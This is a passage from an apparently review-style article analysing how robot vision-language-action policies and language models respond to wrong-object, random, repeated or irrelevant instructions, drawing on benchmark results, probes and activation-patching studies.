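When the command named another object, the policies still went for the original one in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. The same happened with real robots in six scenes, where π0.5 went for the original object 80.8% of the time and GR00T 94.2%.

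All four policies completed the original task more often when the command named the wrong object than when it was a random sentence. The wrong-object command had the usual form, which may have been enough to trigger the usual behaviour, as with Flan-T5 when it was given familiar instructions for the wrong task. The drop in success with random sentences is therefore weak evidence that these policies use the meaning of their commands.

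π0.5 still succeeded 81.5% of the time on Goal when random nouns replaced the object names, even though the ten tasks share a scene. The remaining words probably helped. "Turn on" can identify the stove task whatever noun follows it, much as shuffled words can still identify a language task.

### Commands that retrieve another trained behavior

When the new command belongs to another trained task in the same scene, VLAs often follow it. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, gave eight policies the command for a different task in the Goal suite. The policies completed the named task in 75.8% to 98.8% of attempts and never completed the original one. With an empty command, none of them succeeded in more than 9.2% of attempts. In another suite, however, a command for a different task can have little effect on the robot.

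Following a trained command does not require the robot to understand a new one. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, changed commands or scenes so that the right action was no longer one the robot had practised. For example, they asked π0.5 to put a plate on the cabinet, and it put a bowl there, as it had in training. They labelled what the robot did in 381 attempts:

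| Behaviour of π0.5 | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Did the original task | 52% |
| Did another trained task | 15% |
| Combined trained behaviours | about 2% |
| Followed the new requirement, or nearly did | 27% |
| Moved without a coherent plan | 4% |

In total, 69% of the attempts repeated familiar behaviour, compared with 73% for GR00T N1.7. On Goal, π0.5 often switched to another trained task, while on Long it usually kept to the original one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the command selects a familiar behaviour and the camera then helps the robot carry it out. This explains how a policy can react to language and still do the wrong thing.

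The 69% depends on which changes the researchers chose. In 90 of the attempts, the familiar behaviour could still have been right, for example because the object had moved only 10 centimetres. Without those attempts, the share rises to 87%. The figure also depends on people's judgement of what the robot was doing, but a second person's labels for 117 attempts agreed fairly well with the first person's.

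When Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and then shifted them by 10 centimetres, the arm followed the wrong object, the one that had taken the target's usual place. Its adjustment to the shift shows that the robot was locating that object visually rather than simply repeating recorded movements.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, compared six VLAs on five Object tasks and found two patterns. When the command named another object in the scene, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to where the original target belonged. π0, π0-FAST and, in most attempts, π0.5 responded to the new command but went to where the newly named object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else.

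This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 usually went for the original object. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, and they measured different things. If the original target was where the newly named object used to be, an arm that went to that remembered position would also reach the original target. Recording only which object the robot picked up would not distinguish going to a remembered position from going for the original target.

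Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training examples in which the same command required different movements in different scenes, and by using these examples in pairs during training. This raised π0.5's success from 36% to 59% on LIBERO-PRO tasks with swapped objects. On a real robot, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40. But the scenes have to differ enough to indicate which movement is right. In an early version, the paired scenes looked too similar, and success on the ordinary Object tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

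*LangForce* changed the training objective to reward the policy when the command is easier to guess from the image and the planned actions than from the image alone. This raised the average success rate in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%.

### Reading and changing the internal signals

A policy may fail to follow a changed command because its network does not encode the change, or because that information does not affect its movements. Researchers can investigate this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the network's internal activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it.

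Grant and colleagues trained probes to tell which type of prompt a policy had received, such as a correct, empty or negated one. The probes were right over 99% of the time in every policy that takes language. Jiang and colleagues used probes to identify the requested object and got nearly perfect results, including in scenes where the robot picked up something else.

These results show that the new command reaches the layers examined. They are weaker evidence about whether the model understands it, because the prompt types differ in obvious ways and the text contains the name of the requested object. Jiang and colleagues took their readings from the parts of the network that process the command, where we would expect the name to be recoverable.

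They also used attention to estimate how much each input contributed directly to π0.5's movements. The command accounted for 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO and about 1.7% on RoboTwin. But a random sentence still lowered π0.5's RoboTwin success from 72.8% to 48.9%. A command with a small direct contribution can still have a large effect because it can also influence the movements indirectly, through the parts of the network that process the image.

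Zhang and colleagues separated these routes in π0.5. On one route, the command affects how the model processes the image, and the image then guides the arm. On the other, the part of the model that generates movements reads the command directly. The researchers moved the target object, left the command unchanged, and blocked one route at a time:

| Blocked route | Attempts that reached the moved object |
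|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Direct from the command | 64 of 200 |

The route through the image helped the robot find the object, while the direct route pulled the arm back to the object's old position. When the object was in its usual place, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot reached it in 199 of 200 attempts, so a standard test would not have revealed the conflict. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the image route and suppressed the direct one, success on tasks with moved objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training.

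Activation patching is a related method, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on a correct command and on a corrupted one. They then repeated the corrupted run, but restored one layer's activations from the correct run:

*effect of a layer = error with that layer restored − error with the corrupted command*

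The error measures how far the predicted movements are from those in the original demonstration. If restoring a layer changes the error a lot, that layer carries command information that affects the movements. In GR00T, these were mostly early layers, close to where the command enters the part of the model that generates movements. In π0.5, they included the first layers and some later ones.

Rephrasing the command or naming an object that was not in the scene had little effect on either model's predicted movements. An empty command or a reversed direction, such as "right" instead of "left", had a large effect. Reversed directions could have had more effect than absent objects because they may still refer to a real place in the scene. Wulff and Cangelosi did not let the robot act on the corrupted commands, so a large change in the predicted movements does not show that the new movements were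 correct.

Some of the results for π0.5 are also uncertain because they rely on a faster approximation of patching. Its estimates correlated strongly with those from exact patching for GR00T (0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign.

Chen and colleagues tested whether they could redirect a moving robot by replacing the information that π0.5 passes to its movement generator with information from another task. The arm ended up nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, and in none of the control attempts. It never completed the other task. The replacement included the other scene's image as well as its command, so the command alone may not have caused the change.

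Grant and colleagues also overwrote activations inside the movement generator with recorded ones. π0.5 then followed the other task's path 99.6% of the time, and they conclude that policies store movements tied to fixed positions. In a test with a real arm, they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres. The overwritten policy went to the old position in all 50 attempts, while the arm went to the new position without the overwriting. The fixed path may therefore reflect the recorded activations more than the policy's normal behaviour, which would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that the policy adjusts to small shifts.

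### Stray words in LIBERO-Plus

Some of the evidence on robustness also comes from commands that contain unintended text. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, with changes to conditions such as camera angle and lighting. Ide and colleagues found that in 8,493 variants (84.7%), the command includes the settings for these changes. For example, a command to put alphabet soup in a basket might end with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Users had already reported the problem for one model.

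The stray text appears in every variant except the 1,537 that deliberately reword the command. It therefore does not affect the benchmark's language scores, but a test of a new camera angle also tests whether the policy can handle irrelevant text.

Ide and colleagues removed the stray text and retested ten policies. Eight policies' scores changed by at most 8.2 points on any suite. SmolVLA gained between 17.7 and 40.8 points, and SmolVLA-LP, a version trained on LIBERO-Plus data, gained between 28.4 and 51.7. On the Object variants, π0 scored 36.5 points higher than SmolVLA-LP with the stray text but 12.4 points lower without it.

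Adding the same number of ordinary words harmed performance similarly, so the settings were not the cause. Ide and colleagues then added words to the commands in the standard Object suite. The table shows the change in success after adding two random words from a list of 200, such as "penguin" and "midnight", and the success rate after adding 32 neutral words, such as "perhaps" and "meanwhile".

| Policy | Original command | Change with 2 random words | Success with 32 neutral words |
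|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA-LP | 87.4 | −69.1 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 69.0 | −36.3 | 0.4 |
| π0 | 65.4 | −4.5 | 59.6 |
| π0.5 | 83.2 | −0.5 | 66.8 |
| EVO-1 | 83.6 | −1.0 | 84.6 |
| MolmoAct2 | 99.8 | −0.1 | 99.0 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.8 | +0.2 | 100.0 |
| X-VLA | 99.2 | +0.4 | 99.2 |

When given two random words, one policy lost 69 points and another lost 36, but no other policy lost more than 4.5. Testing only SmolVLA would suggest that VLAs are extremely sensitive to their commands, while testing only X-VLA would suggest that irrelevant words hardly affect them. But when given another task's command on Goal, both policies usually did the task it named, SmolVLA in 82.8% of attempts and X-VLA in 98.8%.

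Whether a policy needs its command depends as much on the suite as on the model. Every policy needs its command on the Goal suite, because the scene fits ten tasks. On Object, the scene fits only one trained task, so each policy's training determines whether it uses the command. Even within Object, different kinds of corruption can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. SmolVLA failed completely with an empty command in Grant and colleagues' test, and it lost much of its success when Ide and colleagues added two words. But when Zhang and colleagues named another object in the scene, it still went to the original target's place. These studies may have used different versions of SmolVLA, but together they suggest that a policy can depend heavily on the wording of its command while ignoring which object it names.

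## Irrelevant and repeated text in prompts to general language models

The robot policies in the previous section learned a narrow set of tasks. General language models are trained much more broadly, and researchers often test them by changing only the prompt. Researchers did this in every experiment in this section except one, in which they trained small networks from scratch to see how the networks respond to repeated instructions.

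### Random words alongside demonstrations

Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, prompted ten models on ten tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, eight of which were classification. The full prompt had a task instruction and four demonstrations. A short instruction, such as "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?", followed the text in each demonstration and the test item. The researchers replaced both kinds of instruction with random English words totalling the same number of tokens.

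The table gives the average score over all ten tasks, using exact match for classification and ROUGE-L for the other two.

| Model | Demonstrations only | With random words | With real instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 28.1 | 40.4 | 40.7 |
| GPT-J 6B | 34.9 | 41.5 | 42.6 |
| Llama 7B | 40.8 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 33.7 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| OPT 30B | 38.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 |
| OPT-IML-Max 30B | 49.0 | 49.8 | 67.7 |
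| Vicuna 33B | 48.5 | 50.5 | 61.7 |
| OPT 66B | 38.6 | 42.6 | 45.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 49.1 | 48.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama-2 70B chat | 48.8 | 52.7 | 63.4 |

Random words helped GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, about as much as real instructions did. They did not help Llama-2-70B, which scored 52.1% on the classification tasks with random words, 53.8% with demonstrations alone and 72.3% with real instructions.

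GPT-2 XL's gain probably came from answering in the right format more often. With demonstrations alone, it averaged 32.6% on the eight classification tasks, below the roughly 41% expected from guessing among the permitted labels, so it must often have written something that was not a label. With random words added, it averaged 47.6%, only a little better than guessing.

Shivagunde and colleagues conclude that models with at least 30 billion parameters are more sensitive to the meaning of the prompt. Size can't be the whole explanation, because replacing real instructions with random words lowered OPT-66B's score by only 3.3 points. The same change lowered OPT-30B's score by 5.1 points and that of its instruction-tuned version, OPT-IML-Max, by 17.9. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have made that model rely more on meaning, although its tuning data may have included some of the test tasks.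 Llama-2-70B, which was not instruction-tuned, lost 16.3 points, so a capable base model can also depend on what its instructions mean.

### Repeating the short instruction

Shivagunde and colleagues also varied how many of the four demonstrations included the short instruction, but always kept the copy after the test item. In the columns for random words, the task instruction was random too.

| Demonstrations with the short instruction | GPT-2 XL: real | Random | OPT-IML-Max: real | Random | Llama-2 70B: real | Random |
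|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 0.6 | 59.0 | 0.2 | 35.1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 40.6 | 33.0 | 63.2 | 35.0 | 62.0 | 37.7 |
| 2 | 40.9 | 35.9 | 63.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 49.2 |
| 3 | 43.2 | 35.8 | 65.8 | 50.9 | 64.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 67.7 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 48.2 |

The first copy makes by far the largest difference, even when it is nonsense. The researchers conclude that repeated text improves performance whether or not it is relevant. But the prompts in the top row have a separate problem, because every demonstration goes straight from the text to the label, while the test item has an extra sentence before the answer. The model has no example of what comes after that sentence.

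Another condition supports this explanation. When the prompt kept the task instruction but had no short instruction anywhere, including after the test item, GPT-2 XL scored 30.4 and Llama-2-70B scored 55.9. These scores are about 20 points higher than those in the top row, although the prompts contained less repetition. The low scores therefore come mainly from the mismatch between the demonstrations and the test item. OPT-IML-Max was an exception, scoring slightly higher with a lone real instruction (59.0) than with none (55.1). Instruction tuning had presumably trained it to answer a question even when nothing similar appeared earlier in the prompt.

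GPT-2 XL's results with one random copy also show that the higher scores can mean little. It scored exactly 50% on the two-label tasks, 33% on the three-label task, 25% on the four-label task and 16% on the six-label task, which a model would also score by giving the same label every time. The copy had taught GPT-2 XL to produce a label, but apparently not how to choose between labels.

### Copies of one instruction and independent wordings

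Random words contain no information about the task, so repeating them adds none. A real instruction does contain information, but if a template copies it into every record, a reader learns nothing new from the later copies. Four people's independent descriptions of the task, if they agree, are stronger evidence together than any one of them.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, studied whether a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns this distinction. In the language of probability, each independent wording adds a term to the log-odds of one task over another:

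*log-odds of subtraction over addition = starting log-odds + sum over independent wordings of ln [p(wording | subtraction) ÷ p(wording | addition)]*

In their experiment, a wording that matched a task had a probability of 0.65 under that task and 0.175 under each of the others. One such wording adds ln(0.65 ÷ 0.175), or 1.31, to the log odds of the matching task over another, which multiplies the odds by 3.7. Four copies of it still add 1.31 in total, while four independent wordings add 5.25 and multiply the odds by about 190.

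Tong and colleagues trained tiny two-layer networks from scratch on addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17). Every demonstration was 0 and 0 giving 0, which is true of all three operations, so only the instructions could identify the task. The instructions were short lists of numbers rather than sentences. Some of the numbers carried evidence about the task, and others only distinguished one "wording" from another.

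A prompt had *N* instruction positions filled by *K* distinct wordings, each copied *N/K* times. The researchers trained separate networks on three kinds of data:

- one wording copied to every position
- several independent wordings, each copied equally often
- an independently drawn wording in every position

Individual instructions had the same distribution in all three, so the networks could learn how to treat copies only from the way the positions varied together.

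At test time, each prompt came in two versions. The anchor version contained instructions that favoured addition, and the mismatch version contained instructions that favoured subtraction. Everything else was the same, including the pattern of copies. For each version, Tong and colleagues took the log-probability of the subtraction answer minus that of the addition answer. They then subtracted the anchor result from the mismatch result and fitted a line:

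*shift = constant + b<sub>N</sub> × N + b<sub>K</sub> × K*

| Training data | b<sub>N</sub>, per position (95% interval) | b<sub>K</sub>, per distinct wording (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One copied wording | −0.00020 (−0.00079 to 0.00040) | 0.00003 (0.00000 to 0.00006) |
| Several wordings, each copied | 0.00124 (−0.00108 to 0.00347) | 0.00033 (0.00021 to 0.00045) |
| Independent wording in every position | −0.00173 (−0.00702 to 0.00377) | 0.00123 (0.00096 to 0.00152) |

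The networks trained on several wordings responded more strongly when the prompt had more distinct wordings, while those trained on a single copied wording showed no clear response. The architecture was the same, so the difference must have come from the training data. Tong and colleagues take this as confirmation that a network can learn to count distinct wordings instead of copies.

The coefficients are far too small to support such a strong interpretation. With each extra wording, an ideal reasoner trained on the second kind of data would shift by 1.31 towards subtraction in one version and 1.31 towards addition in the other, a difference of about 2.62. The measured figure is roughly 8,000 times smaller. At that rate, going from one wording to 64 would change the odds by about 2%. A network could reasonably stop responding once a few wordings had made it nearly certain, but responding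 properly to even those few would produce a much steeper line.

The results also do not establish that copies have no effect. For the networks trained on several copied wordings, the interval for *N* includes values ten times as large as the coefficient for *K*. The results in the third row also differ from what an ideal reasoner would produce. If training fills every position independently, an ideal reasoner should count every position, even when two contain the same wording. The effect of *N* should then be large and the effect of *K* zero, but the networks showed a small effect of *K* and no clear effect of *N*. The experiment is good evidence that training data can alter how a network treats repeated instructions, but not that these networks learned to weigh the evidence correctly.

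The same distinction predicts when demonstrations can overcome a wrong instruction. If one wrong instruction covers the whole prompt, it adds a fixed penalty, which the growing evidence from correct demonstrations can outweigh. If each demonstration comes with a different wrong instruction, the penalty can grow too. Tong and colleagues tested this on two pretrained Qwen3 models, without further training, using demonstrations that were three-digit sums with the plus sign replaced. When the replacement was always a multiplication sign, the models became more confident in the correct sum as the number of demonstrations rose towards 50. When the sign varied among multiplication, division and subtraction, their confidence stayed low and erratic.

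This fits the prediction, but the test used only one sum, and a simpler explanation would also work. If the prompt uses the multiplication sign consistently, the model can learn that it means "add" there, which it can't do if the signs keep changing.

### Searching for irrelevant prompts that work

Shivagunde and colleagues drew their random words without checking which ones worked best, while Batorski and colleagues searched for irrelevant prompts that raised a model's score. A successful search shows that some irrelevant prompts work, but gives little evidence about whether a typical one does.

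The search left the tested model's parameters unchanged. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 prompts for a benchmark, and a filter rejected any that contained banned words. The tested model then answered training questions with each prompt. The best five became seeds for 24 new prompts, and after three such rounds the strongest candidates were compared on a validation set. The reported accuracy is the winning prompt's score on separate test questions, so it does not simply reflect luck on the questions used for selection.

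Prompts for mathematics could not use words such as "arithmetic", "equation", "proof", "calculate" and "number". Medical prompts could not mention diagnosis or patients, and prompts for murder mysteries could not mention clues or deduction. The researchers also told the prompt writer to avoid words such as "correct", "precise" and "verify". The resulting prompts consisted mostly of atmospheric details, such as sealed chambers, night watches and silent rites.

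The prompts still contained instructions, since each had to tell the model to answer the user's question directly and specify how to present the final answer. The prompt writer also knew which benchmark it was writing for, and the researchers encouraged it to write prompts that suggested restraint, a steady narrowing of attention and a single final statement. "Irrelevant" therefore describes the prompts' subject better than their effect on a model's responses.

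The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and reasoning. The standard reasoning prompt asks the model to work step by step. PromptWizard is a program that optimises a prompt for a known task.

| Model | Standard reasoning prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt, one per benchmark | Irrelevant prompt shared by all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
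| Llama-3.2 1B | 35.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.8 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

The two smallest models gained little or nothing over the reasoning prompt. OLMo-3-7B gained about eight points, matching PromptWizard, and Qwen3.5-27B gained 13, beating PromptWizard by five points.

The choice of irrelevant text mattered. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 92.0% on GSM8K with its own prompts, 83.1% with the reasoning prompt, and 79.3% when a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the candidates. Batorski and colleagues also wrote some random unrelated prompts, including one about restoring a lighthouse lens, but used them only to measure similarity in meaning. Testing a model's accuracy with these prompts would have been the most direct way to separate the effect of irrelevance from the effect of the search.

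### Answer format, response length and hidden hints

The gibberish test comes closest to removing a prompt's atmosphere while keeping its practical instructions. The researchers asked for prompts in which 65% to 90% of the tokens were meaningless. The prompts could also include up to about 20 ordinary English words and a plain rule for presenting the answer. The researchers searched for effective gibberish prompts with the same method as before, using only GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

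| Model | Best of seven general prompts | Irrelevant prose | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 36.7 | 32.2 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 40.0 | 31.9 | 29.3 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 34.4 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 54.4 | 55.2 |

Batorski and colleagues give lower figures for the best general prompt with Llama (28.9) and OLMo (25.6), but their main results include higher figures, which are used here. By these higher figures, only Qwen3.5-27B clearly benefited from either kind of irrelevant prompt. It did as well with gibberish as with prose about sealed chambers and silent rites, so the content of the prose probably didn't help it. The short English instructions may have been enough to produce the benefit, perhaps with some help from the search.

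Answer format can explain at least part of the wider pattern. The researchers tested prompts found for OLMo on other benchmarks, and most transferred poorly. Prompts from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, gave OLMo 14.2% on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, compared with 89.7% for prompts found on GSM8K itself. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.1% with the medical prompts. The prompts presumably asked for an option letter where the scoring required a number, so this score does not show that the model had lost the ability to do arithmetic. OLMo's accuracy fell much less when prompts were moved between the two mathematics benchmarks.

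The searched prompts for GSM8K also had to mark the answer with "####", as the dataset's own solutions do, while the handwritten prompts used "Final Answer:". A scorer or a model might handle one marker better than the other. A prompt reduced to its formatting rule scored near chance on murder mysteries, which is evidence against format as the full explanation. But that test used Qwen3.5-0.8B, and on that model the full irrelevant prompt did no better than the reasoning prompt.

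Response length is harder to rule out. The researchers' prompts were about a third as long as PromptWizard's, so the gains did not come from longer prompts, but they did not compare answer lengths. With the reasoning prompt, Qwen3.5-27B got only 33% on both MATH500 and GPQA, although it solved 83% of GSM8K. If a limit cut off some of its longer answers, a prompt that encouraged restraint could raise the score without improving the reasoning. This would also explain why one shared prompt worked as well for this model as seven separate ones. A rerun should record answer lengths and cut-off answers, and use the same answer marker for every prompt.

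Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make a model always choose option A. With the prompts they found, Qwen3.5-27B chose A on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% when told directly to pick the first answer. But these prompts were hardly irrelevant, since the researchers had suggested phrases such as "the initial path is the only path", which a capable reader could take as a hint. With gibberish, the rate dropped to 56.7%, so the model seems to have responded to what the hints meant.

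Prompts meant to produce prime numbers on GSM8K did not work. All four models gave primes 14% to 15% of the time, probably because that is roughly how often their ordinary answers are prime. When asked directly for one, Qwen3.5-27B gave a prime 65.7% of the time.

### Guidance for the wrong household task

Swapping one useful text for another avoids some of these problems, because both have the same style and purpose. In *HarnessMinusMinus*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made such a swap with Qwen3.5-9B as an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The developers had refined the agent's guidance using results from training tasks, without changing the model's parameters.

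The guidance had one paragraph of advice for the type of chore, such as heating an object, and one of general advice. To create the mismatch, the researchers replaced the first paragraph with the one for another of the six chore types and kept the general advice. They ran each condition three times on the same 2,133 tasks.

| Guidance | Average success |
|---|---|
| Right type of chore, plus general advice | 65.7% |
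| Right type of chore only | 62.0% |
| General advice only | 49.2% |
| Wrong type of chore, plus general advice | 48.3% |
| None | 41.7% |
| Neutral symbols of the same length | 41.4% |

Advice for the wrong type of chore lowered success by 17 points, which made it about as useful as no type-specific advice. Success was still higher than with no guidance, because the prompt kept the general paragraph. The neutral symbols made almost no difference, so the benefit of the right guidance did not come from a longer prompt. This agent's improvement depended on the content of the advice, whereas GPT-2 XL improved about as much with random words.

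Even with the wrong advice, the agent completed nearly half of the tasks, so it did not always carry out the wrong chore. The prompt still contained the actual goal, so an agent could disregard advice that did not fit. However, the agent took more actions with the wrong advice, averaging 34 model calls per task (one per action), compared with 27 with the right advice.

The 17-point loss also depends on how the researchers paired the chores. They listed the six types alphabetically and gave each one the advice for a neighbouring type, so each type was paired with only one wrong set of advice. Advice about heating an object might do little harm when the chore is to cool it, because both chores require the agent to find the object and take it to an appliance. Testing every pairing would show how much of the loss comes from missing advice and how much from misleading advice.
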